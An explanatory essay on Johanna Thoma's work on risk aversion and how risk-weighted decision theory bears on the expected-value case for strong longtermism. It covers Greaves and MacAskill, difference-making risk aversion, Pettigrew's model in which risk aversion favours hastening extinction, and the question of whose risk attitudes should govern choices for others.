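# Johanna Thoma on risk aversion and the case for longtermism

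## The expected value argument for longtermism and Thoma's work on risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities of our time. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar calls for long-term planning on climate change or poverty, which covers decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the far future is the most important consideration in our biggest decisions. Its defenders usually argue that preventing human extinction, or otherwise steering the far future, has the highest expected value of anything we can do. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

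Johanna Thoma, Professor of Ethics at the University of Bayreuth, works on decision theory, which studies how to choose when the outcomes of one's options are uncertain. Much of her writing concerns people who depart from expected value because they are averse to risk, meaning they give bad possible outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. If such people can be perfectly rational, it matters a good deal how the longtermist argument uses expected value.

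### From the size of the future to strong longtermism

The standard version of the argument comes from *The case for strong longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). Their thesis is about the most important decisions we face today, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money, or which career a graduate should choose. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now, and does much more good then than in the near future.

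Greaves and MacAskill start by estimating how many people might live in the future. If humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammalian species, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ future people. Settling the solar system could raise the figure to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. Nobody knows which of these futures will come about, if any, but the largest possibilities dominate the average. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the 10¹⁴ by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill adopt 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think it too low if anything. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴ for readers who give no credence to space settlement or to conscious digital beings. All three estimates are means, so this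 first step already relies on expected value, and the median future may well be far smaller.

A vast future gives us no reason to act if our influence on it fades with time. Greaves and MacAskill respond with what they call persistent states, which are conditions the world stays in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. If something we do now changes the probability that the world ends up in a better persistent state, the effect does not fade. To show that such actions exist, they start with a benchmark from global health, where insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would achieve if spent elsewhere, measured in expected future lives or their equivalent in value.

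| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey from 1996 (money already spent) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main and low estimates, every intervention in the table beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, AI is the only one still in need of funding that does, so a reader who is cautious about the size of the future has to rely on the figure with the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill grant that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least one in a hundred such catastrophes.

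So far the argument has supplied probabilities and values. Ranking the options also takes a rule for combining them, and Greaves and MacAskill use expected value. They take an option's worth, given what we know when we choose, to be the probability-weighted average of its possible values. Objections from risk aversion target this step. The trillion lives in the AI row are a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of catastrophe multiplied by 10²⁴, though any particular $100 will almost certainly change nothing. Someone could accept every figure in the table, combine the figures by a different rule, and get a different ranking. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2024) takes this approach, granting longtermists their view of what is good and their consequentialism but denying that we must therefore maximise expected utility.

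Greaves and MacAskill list expected value among their "inessential" assumptions. They argue that if the correct way of ranking options is risk averse, the case for longtermism seems stronger, because the projects in question reduce catastrophic risks and risk aversion generally favours doing so. Their argument is brief, and Pettigrew thinks risk aversion can count against reducing the risk of extinction. But it is serious enough that a critic cannot simply assume that risk aversion weakens the case for longtermism.

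Greaves and MacAskill name the weakest points of their own argument as the cost-effectiveness figures, our cluelessness about distant effects, and fanaticism, the readiness to give up a sure good for a minute chance of an enormous one. They do not include risk aversion. Their example of fanaticism is a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Worries about fanaticism and risk aversion overlap in practice, but worries about fanaticism concern only extremely small probabilities, while a risk-averse person gives bad outcomes extra weight at ordinary probabilities too.

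### Risk aversion about value

Most people know risk aversion as an attitude to money. A person who prefers $50,000 for certain to an even chance of $110,000 or nothing gives up $5,000 on average. They may do so only because the second $50,000 would improve their life less than the first. In that case, they can turn down the gamble and still maximise expected value, since value does not rise in proportion to money.

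This familiar explanation can't be used against the longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill assume, at least initially, that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. On that view, the billionth happy life adds as much value as the first, whereas extra dollars become less useful the more a person has. Risk aversion can therefore affect the argument only if it is aversion to risk in value itself.

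Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, isolates this kind of risk aversion with an example. You have a life-threatening condition and must choose between two treatments. Neither affects your quality of life, and you value each of your remaining years equally. With Treatment 1 you lose 2 years of life for certain. With Treatment 2 you have a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise lose none. The expected losses are 2 years and 1.8 years, so someone who maximises expected value takes Treatment 2. But you might choose Treatment 1 to avoid the risk of losing 18 years, and you can't be doing so because later years matter less to you, since you value every year equally. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational.

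Expected value has no place for the second choice. The best-known theory that does is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013, building on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. It adds to probabilities and utilities a risk function r, which represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. List the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best as o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and utilities u(o₁), u(o₂), …, u(oₙ). Then:

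REU = u(o₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of reaching at least that level. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A common choice for a risk-averse agent is r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight. For example, an improvement with a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.81.

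Thoma states the formula in general terms. Applying it to her example, with each lost year as −1, gives these scores:

- Treatment 1: −2, whatever the risk function, since nothing is uncertain.
- Treatment 2 with r(p) = p: −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8.
- Treatment 2 with r(p) = p²: −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42.

The risk-neutral agent takes the gamble and the risk-averse agent refuses it, though they agree on every probability and on the value of every outcome. The risk-averse agent in effect gives the loss of 18 years a weight of 0.19, though its probability is only 0.1. Much milder risk aversion would also lead an agent to refuse the gamble. An agent prefers Treatment 1 whenever r(0.9) is below 16/18, or about 0.889, and an exponent of 1.12 instead of 2 is enough for that.

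### Permissiveness and how to model it

Many decision theorists now think both patients are rational. Thoma uses the term "permissiveness under risk" for the general claim that people who value outcomes alike and agree on the probabilities may rationally choose differently. She describes three ways of building it into a formal theory.

One can keep expected utility theory and represent attitudes to risk through the shape of the utility function. The patient who chooses Treatment 1 then has a utility function on which losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad as losing 2, even though they judge it to be only nine times as bad when no risk is involved, so utility no longer measures value alone. This approach preserves the axioms of expected utility theory, which many people find compelling. But it cannot accommodate some common patterns of choice, above all the one that the economist Maurice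 Allais described in 1953. In a standard version, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money fits both preferences.

Buchak gives risk its own function, as in the formula above. Utility can then again measure how much the agent values outcomes, and permissiveness means allowing different choices of r. The theory is also supposed to accommodate Allais's pattern. But Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Risk writ large* (2017) that the version of REU in Buchak's book turns out risk-seeking on one natural description of the Allais gambles, which includes the agent's wider prospects as well as the immediate prizes.

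The remaining approach allows people to value chances themselves. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley assign utility to propositions such as "there is a 10% chance of losing 18 years". A risk-neutral patient rates that chance at −1.8, a tenth of the loss. Another patient may rate it below −2 and choose Treatment 1. Paul Weirich similarly proposes a separate penalty for an option's riskiness. Here, any penalty above 0.2 life-years would lead the patient to choose Treatment 1. Weirich allows different degrees of risk aversion but rules out a taste for risk.

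The approaches also disagree about what an attitude to risk is. Buchak treats it as a way of pursuing what one wants, while Stefánsson and Bradley treat it as part of what one wants. Greaves and MacAskill consider the difference between a curved utility function and a risk function unimportant for their purposes. They may be right if the only question is whether some risk-averse ranking favours reducing catastrophic risks. This is less clear when we ask whose attitude should count in a decision that affects other people, and Thoma thinks the answer to that question depends heavily on which account is correct.

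Permissiveness also raises a difficulty that the reply about risk-averse rankings does not cover. Greaves and MacAskill consider replacing one correct ranking, the risk-neutral one, with another that is risk averse. If permissiveness is true, there may be no single correct attitude to risk, and probabilities and values together do not settle what to choose. A longtermist can answer that permissiveness is a thesis about rational choice, while strong longtermism, as set out above, is a thesis about which options are better. Two people may both be rational even if one of them chooses the worse option. This answer needs an independent account of what makes one gamble better than another. Jacob Nebel and Buchak, whose proposal Thoma mentions, hold that when reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which is better for the person concerned. Extending their view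 from one person's good to the good of the world would take further argument. If the extension succeeded, the longtermist ranking would be determinate only where all reasonable attitudes to risk supported it.

### Thoma's papers and the Global Priorities Institute

Thoma received her doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2017. She writes on the University of Bayreuth's page *Prof. Dr. Johanna Thoma* that she joined the London School of Economics in 2016 and moved to Bayreuth in 2023. In 2022 she was a visiting researcher at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), the Oxford research centre that published the 2021 version of the argument for strong longtermism. Greaves was GPI's founding director.

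Thoma's connection with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) goes back at least to June 2021, when she gave a talk called "What's wrong with pure risk paternalism?" at its *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021). Longtermism was one of the workshop's two themes, but her abstract does not mention it. She asked how far doctors and policy-makers should defer to the risk attitudes of the people their decisions affect, a question she took up at length in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (*Philosophy Compass*, 2023). GPI opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, which lists many publications but none by Thoma.

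Thoma has published no paper devoted to longtermism or human extinction, and has made no known statement for or against the longtermist argument. Her publication lists on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, and in the University of Bayreuth's catalogue (2026) contain nothing on either subject. She also did not contribute to *Essays on Longtermism*, where Greaves and MacAskill's paper reappeared in 2025.

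Thoma's relevant papers are about risk in general, or about risk in health and public policy. Besides her article with Weisberg, the main one is *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019). In it she argues that, on common assumptions, agents who follow REU over a long series of choices end up choosing approximately as expected utility theory recommends. So she criticizes REU, the theory that opponents of longtermism are most likely to borrow. But she does not defend expected utility theory either, since in another paper she argues that instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking means to one's ends, is more permissive than it.

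*Time for caution* (Thoma 2022) examines precautionary principles in public policy. These principles call for safeguards once a possible harm is likely and severe enough. Thoma argues that they work only if they constrain decisions over time, because small risks add up. In a book chapter from the same year, she asked whom an artificial agent acts for when it takes risks on people's behalf. Her 2025 article on health spending is closest to the example of the two treatments. Health economists usually maximise the expected number of quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the state of health in it. Thoma objects that this defers to people's valuations of health but ignores their attitudes to risk.

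## A donor's choice between a certain benefit and a small chance of preventing extinction

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund a project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.500001. If survival is worth 10¹² lives and extinction is worth nothing, the project saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the alternative. A donor who maximises expected value will therefore fund the project. A risk-averse donor's choice depends on what they are risk averse about.

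### One's own impact and the fate of the world

Some donors care about the difference their gift makes, meaning how much better things go than if they had given nothing. For such a donor, the project offers a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹² lives and otherwise has no effect. If they follow REU with r(p) = p², they give that chance a weight of one in a trillion, so the project scores 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1, while saving 1,000 lives for certain scores 1,000.

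A donor with the same risk function might instead care about how the world turns out, whoever is responsible. If they give nothing, humanity has an even chance of surviving, which scores 0.5² × 10¹², or 250 billion. Funding the project raises the score to 0.500001² × 10¹², an increase of about 1,000,000. Saving the 1,000 lives adds only 1,000, so this donor funds the project.

Both donors agree on every probability and value. They choose differently because one squares the tiny chance that the gift matters, which makes it far smaller. The other squares the chance that humanity survives, which barely changes the gap between 0.5 and 0.500001.

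Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use the term "difference-making risk aversion" for aversion to risk in one's own impact. They report anecdotally that many donors accept that preventing extinction has the higher expected value but still prefer global health because it seems less risky. In their example, Evie has $1,000 to give, and the chance that her money would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Preferring global health because it seems less risky makes sense for her only if she is thinking about her own impact. The same is true of donors who propose to ignore tiny probabilities, because Evie's chance of making a difference is tiny, while the risk of extinction may be quite large.

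Thoma's example of the two treatments involves the other kind of risk aversion. The patient wants to avoid losing 18 years of life, and does not separately want to be the one whose choice saved those years. If Thoma's arguments about rational risk aversion carry over to giving, the closest parallel is a donor who is risk averse about the fate of the world.

### The case against difference-making risk aversion

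Greaves and colleagues hold that a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world, and they judge donors' preferences by this standard. They argue that difference-making risk aversion fails it even when only one person is acting. In their example, a coin toss affects how good the world will be, and the donor can do nothing, choose A or choose B. They don't specify the size of B's advantage on tails, and the figures below use 10.

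| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |

Depending on a coin toss, A yields 10 or 20, and B yields 10 or 30. B stochastically dominates A, which means that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels, such as 30. Someone who cared only about the world seems to have no reason to prefer A. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 however the coin lands, while B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 30 on tails. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value of the difference made is 10 for A and 7.5 for B, so a donor who is risk averse about their own impact picks A.

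Greaves and colleagues also argue that such donors can together do less good than they could have. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky one saves four lives or none, with equal chances, and exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. With r(p) = p², the safe project scores 1.5 for each donor and the risky one scores 1. Both therefore choose the safe project, and together they achieve the equivalent of three lives saved. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

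The argument about Rio and Renzo is less secure than the coin example. In a talk on the paper, Greaves grants that it may leave some people unmoved, because neither donor can change what both of them do. Greaves and colleagues also describe two donors who care only about the world but differ in how risk averse they are. These donors, too, can end up with a result that is certainly worse than one they could have had. One response Greaves and colleagues consider is that benevolence may require a particular degree of risk aversion. If so, permissiveness under risk would not extend to benevolent giving. The coin example avoids these complications because it involves a single donor.

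None of this makes difference-making risk aversion irrational or immoral, and Greaves and colleagues do not say that it is. They suggest that people who have it may want their own lives to be meaningful, and a sacrifice that almost certainly changes nothing seems a poor way to achieve that. But they doubt that this motive is coherent in someone who looks for meaning in doing good, because a preference that goes against the good of the world would undercut that meaning. A donor who simply wants to have mattered can keep the preference, but wanting a satisfying gift is no objection to strong longtermism, which is a claim about which options are better.

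### Buchak on insurance and lottery tickets

Risk aversion about the fate of the world can also count against some longtermist projects. Lara Buchak discussed how it should affect charitable giving in a lecture at the Global Priorities Institute in May 2019. She compared three kinds of programme and assumed, to isolate the effect of risk, that all three have the same expected value:

- A health programme makes every possible future slightly better.
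- "Existential insurance" lowers a small probability of something terrible, such as extinction, nuclear war or catastrophic warming.
- An "existential lottery ticket" raises a small probability of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies or overcoming death.

The insurance improves the worst outcomes and the lottery ticket improves the best, so a risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, the health programme second and the lottery ticket third. A risk-seeking donor ranks them in the opposite order. Because real programmes differ in expected value, Buchak concluded only that a health programme has to be a good deal better in other respects to justify choosing it over existential insurance, at least if donors should be risk averse on behalf of future people, as she believes.

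The project in the opening example falls exactly between insurance and a lottery ticket. With r(p) = p², a small increase in a probability p is weighted by about 2p. At p = 0.5 that weight is 1, so the risk-averse donor valued the project at about 1,000,000, as a risk-neutral donor would. The risk-averse donor would value the same project at about 1,800,000 if humanity already had a 90% chance of surviving, and at about 20,000 if the chance were only 1%.

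Greaves and MacAskill reply that risk aversion favours reducing catastrophic risks, which fits a world in which a good future is likely. But much of their expected number of future people comes from the possibility that humanity settles space. If that is improbable, the value of preventing extinction lies largely in a small chance of a vast future, and a risk-averse donor will discount it heavily. The project may still beat the alternative. In the example it does so even at 1%, but by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000.

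Buchak treated uncertainty about the probabilities separately. Donors know roughly what a health programme achieves, whereas a project to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by twice the expected amount or not at all. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities will therefore value both the insurance and the lottery ticket less. If they are also risk averse, as Buchak thinks most people are, the choice between the insurance and the health programme depends on which attitude is stronger. Greaves and colleagues object that this worry, too, is about the donor's own impact. They argue that the risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and that there is no particular reason to think that efforts to reduce it make the world's prospects more uncertain.

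A similar tension arises over whether to split one's donations. Buchak argued that risk-averse donors have reason to divide their money between charities whose success depends on different facts. But she added that this argument may fail if the state of the world is itself a gamble, and that what matters is how donors as a whole spread their money. A donor who cares about the world and knows that everyone else is funding one charity should give everything to another.

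### Pettigrew's miserable futures

In the choice described so far, extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew adds much worse futures, in which humanity survives for a billion years and most people live in unremitting pain. His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
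|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling (long but mediocre, or happy but shorter) | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can give to either of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their original values, so the Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely as well as the happy one.

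The possibility of a miserable future hardly matters to a donor who maximises expected value, because a happy future is a hundred times as likely. A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value. But Pettigrew finds that if the donor follows REU with r(p) = pᵏ and k above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

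Pettigrew regards k = 1.5 as only moderate risk aversion. It makes an even chance of 100 units worth about 35 units for certain. The effect on very small probabilities is much greater. The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from 10 in 100 million to 15 in 100 million. The miserable future therefore has about five times the weight of the happy one, though it is a hundred times less likely. Pettigrew's donor is risk averse about how the world turns out, so the objections to difference-making risk aversion do not apply to this argument.

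In a toy case, a happy future is worth +100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, and 70% of the futures in which humanity survives are happy. If the risk of extinction is 0.5, the probability of a happy future is 0.35 and that of a miserable one is 0.15. The REU is then −100 + r(0.85) × 100 + r(0.35) × 100, since the donor has an 85% chance of avoiding a miserable future and a 35% chance of a happy one. The table shows the results of raising or lowering the risk of extinction.

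| Risk of extinction | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² | REU with r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 20 | −15.5 | −34.3 |
| Cut to 0.4 | 24 | −15.1 | −37.5 |
| Raised to 0.6 | 16 | −14.7 | −29.7 |

With r(p) = p³, preventing extinction makes things worse and hastening it makes them better, as in Pettigrew's model. With r(p) = p², preventing extinction helps slightly, but hastening it helps slightly more, because a risk-averse donor also dislikes not knowing whether humanity will survive, and either one reduces that uncertainty. The p² result is therefore less reassuring for the longtermist than it first appears.

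Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to take his result as proof that one of the assumptions must be wrong, and to reject either longtermists' consequentialism or their account of value. He is agnostic himself, and hopes only that people will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions. He also argues that morality requires even risk-neutral donors to choose in a risk-averse way, which raises the separate issue of whose attitude to risk should count.

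One could instead reject the decision theory. A reader of the version of *longtermism risk and extinction* that Pettigrew posted on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. The reader argued that this is evidence against REU if the theory is supposed to capture ordinary risk aversion. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory has counterintuitive implications too, such as that a 1 in 10¹⁴ increase in the chance of a billion-year future is better than saving a million lives now. That is a fair reply to someone who defends expected utility theory as more intuitive, but it does not show that REU is correct. REU might go wrong at extreme values even if it describes Thoma's patients well.

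### How a longtermist can answer

Disagreement about the risk of extinction won't help the longtermist much. Pettigrew varied this risk from 0 to 1, and the effect of a donation from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and the Quiet End Foundation still ranked first for exponents of 1.5 and above. The probability of a long miserable future matters far more. When the same reader asked what would happen if this probability were thousands of times lower, Pettigrew conceded that his result was "reasonably sensitive" to it, but said that greater risk aversion could make up for a lower probability.

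With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, that is true only if the probability of a miserable future is at least about 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the one he uses. Below that, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at any ordinary degree of risk aversion. Most of the probability it shifts away from extinction goes to middling futures, and their value then outweighs the added risk of misery. Pettigrew stipulates his figure of 1 in 10 million and offers no evidence for it. A longtermist who thinks a miserable future is a hundred times less likely than that can accept REU and still prefer to prevent extinction, though they would have no better evidence for their own figure.

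A longtermist could also say that the donor in these examples is too risk averse, but this reply is less promising. On Pettigrew's figures, the ranking of the two charities reverses at an exponent of about 1.41, at which an even chance of 100 units is worth about 38 units for certain. Plenty of reasonable people are at least that cautious about their own lives. The threshold also varies a good deal with the probabilities. In the toy case, cutting the risk of extinction from 0.5 to 0.4 becomes harmful only at an exponent of about 2.1.

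The best answer is to improve the future instead of lengthening it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a donor who fears a miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For any reduction in the probability of misery, it is better to move that probability to happy or middling futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. In the toy case, raising the risk of extinction to 0.6 lowers the probability of misery from 0.15 to 0.12. If the donor instead leaves the risk of extinction at 0.5 and shifts the same 0.03 from misery to happiness, the expected value rises to 26. The REU rises to −8.1 with p² and −26.4 with p³, both higher than anything in the table.

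Pettigrew considers a related proposal, in which the Happy Future Fund spends part of its money on making better futures more likely if humanity survives. He assumes that the Quiet End Foundation can do the same. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon pulls ahead, but at 2 it stays behind even when this work makes the miserable future nine times less likely relative to the middling ones. His comparison shows that some work on improving the future may not be enough to justify lengthening it. But it leaves out a charity that works only on improvement, which is what Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have in mind. Such a charity would still be longtermist by Pettigrew's definition, which includes improving the lives of future people. A risk-averse donor may therefore have to give up the priority that many longtermists place on preventing extinction, but not longtermism itself.

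Even that depends on an assumption about how the risk of extinction is connected to the risk of a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring about the peaceful end that the Quiet End Foundation promises. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the realistic alternatives, such as engineered climate catastrophe or weapons for a great-power war, would make a miserable future more likely if some people survived. By the same reasoning, a donor who helps to prevent such a war may reduce both risks. The basic version of Pettigrew's model excludes such projects, because it assumes that every reduction in the risk of extinction makes the miserable future more likely.

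## Whose attitude to risk should govern choices that affect future people

A gift that changes humanity's prospects mostly affects people other than the donor, and they may be more or less cautious than the donor is. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma asks how we should choose for other people if rationality is permissive under risk. To keep the question simple, she considers one decision-maker, such as a doctor, and one patient. They agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome would be, and the doctor knows the patient's attitude to risk. Thoma sees three main answers:

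- The doctor may act on any rational attitude to risk, including their own.
- The doctor must adopt one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the patient's attitude is.
- The doctor must defer to the patient's attitude, or to a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

Philosophers have conflicting intuitions about whether we must defer to the risk attitudes of the people we choose for. Buchak thinks we take ourselves to be required to do so. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, because the decision-maker has to answer for a bad result. Thoma replies that if decision-makers may choose which attitude to use, it is unclear why only extra caution should be reasonable. People also do not behave as if they were required to defer. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that what people choose for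 others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose.

### Thoma's test for deference

Thoma first asks why, in choices without risk, a doctor should defer to a patient's view of which outcomes are better. One reason is that the patient's values either determine what is good for them or are the best evidence of it. Another is respect for the patient's autonomy, which matters most when the doctor stands in for someone who would normally decide alone. A policy-maker doesn't stand in for anyone in this way, but perhaps the state should stay neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life. Whether these reasons also apply to attitudes to risk depends on what those attitudes are.

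Suppose a patient would rather lose 2 years of life for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 18, but the doctor takes the chance and the patient loses nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley hold that attitudes to risk express what people value in chances themselves. If so, the doctor has still deprived the patient of something they valued, and the usual reasons for deference apply to risk as they do to outcomes. Buchak holds that attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing one's ends. On her view, the patient got everything they wanted, though the doctor pursued it differently than the patient would have.

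In that case, Thoma thinks, deference does nothing more for the patient's good, and the appeal to autonomy is also doubtful. She gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left of two equally good heads of lettuce. The habit selects one of several acceptable means to the shopper's end, but someone buying lettuce for the shopper would show no disrespect by taking the one on the right. An attitude to risk may matter more than this habit, perhaps because it is part of a person's character or a kind of resolution. Even so, a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

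Deference is hardest to justify on Buchak's own interpretation of REU, which is awkward for critics of longtermism who rely on the theory. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make a similar point in their first objection to Pettigrew. They see little reason for anyone but a legal proxy or an elected representative to take a person's attitude to risk into account if it is only an idiosyncratic judgement about how to pursue that person's goals.

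### Buchak's rule for unknown attitudes

Buchak nevertheless defends deference, and adds that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should use the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) recounts her example of an acquaintance whose injury may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

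Since we don't know how future people feel about risk, she concludes that we should be very risk averse in decisions whose largest effects fall on them. In *Weighing the risks of climate change* (2019), Buchak applies this to climate policy. She would give more weight to worse consequences but still some to better ones, so that the costs of precaution also count.

The rule allows a great deal of caution. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is still reasonable, though close to the limit. Someone with that attitude values an even chance of 100 units or nothing as much as about 17 units for certain. If their risk function has the form r(p) = pᵏ, k is about 2.6, well above the 1.41 at which Pettigrew's ranking of the two charities reverses.

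Buchak defends the rule by arguing that nobody could reasonably fault us for being too careful on their behalf, whereas they could fault us for taking a risk they would have refused. Thoma objects that Buchak does not explain this asymmetry. A person who misses a large benefit because we were too careful also seems to have a complaint. Thoma also cites Hecht's argument that a gamble can be permissible when it offers someone a chance of rising above the threshold of a minimally decent life.

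In later work, Buchak compared choosing for one person under risk to distributing goods among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. Thoma replies that this concern seems to apply just as much when we know the person's attitude to risk, yet under Buchak's rule we must then defer even to someone who likes risk. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, and proposed a single schema for known and unknown attitudes. This schema could answer Thoma, but only if it explains why knowing a person's attitude should change how much their worst-off possible self counts.

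### Pettigrew's argument that everyone must be cautious

Pettigrew uses a weaker version of Buchak's rule to extend his case against preventing extinction to donors who are not risk averse. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They agree on the odds and on how much reaching the summit and a serious injury matter. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that the attitudes of risk-averse people count for more when a decision could cause serious harm.

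Pettigrew proposes combining the risk attitudes of everyone the decision may affect, with extra weight for the more risk averse. Buchak's rule can let the most cautious person decide everything, but his does not. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, he thinks they could not fault us for taking it on their behalf. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would reject the danger. Because most people are risk averse and probably will be in future, he thinks it plausible that even a risk-neutral donor should support the Quiet End Foundation and so hasten extinction.

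That conclusion depends heavily on how one combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew leaves the method open but suggests a weighted average of their risk functions. An option's REU under such an average is the average of its REUs under the individual functions, with the same weights. On his figures, a gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units for a risk-neutral person and subtracts only about 18 million for someone with r(p) = p². So if risk-neutral people have just 2% of the weight and everyone else has r(p) = p², the Happy Future Fund still comes out ahead. Averaging the exponents instead would preserve Pettigrew's result, but he gives no reason to prefer that method.

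Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question what the example of the hikers shows. They think it more natural to say that the leader should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This requirement would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might well be risk averse.

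### Deference and the total good

When a decision affects several people, deferring to their attitudes to risk can conflict with doing the most good. In Mogensen's example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p², and someone must decide whether to leave their welfare as it is or let a coin toss determine it.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 |
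| Let the coin decide | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

For each of them, the coin toss has a risk-weighted value of 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both would rather keep their 5. But the toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so anyone who wants the greatest total must choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

Thoma points out that deferring to individuals seems to commit us to ex ante Pareto, the principle that if everyone prefers one risky option to another, the person choosing for them should prefer it too. Several results in social choice theory, which studies how to choose for groups, show that this principle conflicts with others that are hard to give up, such as preferring an option that is sure to turn out better.

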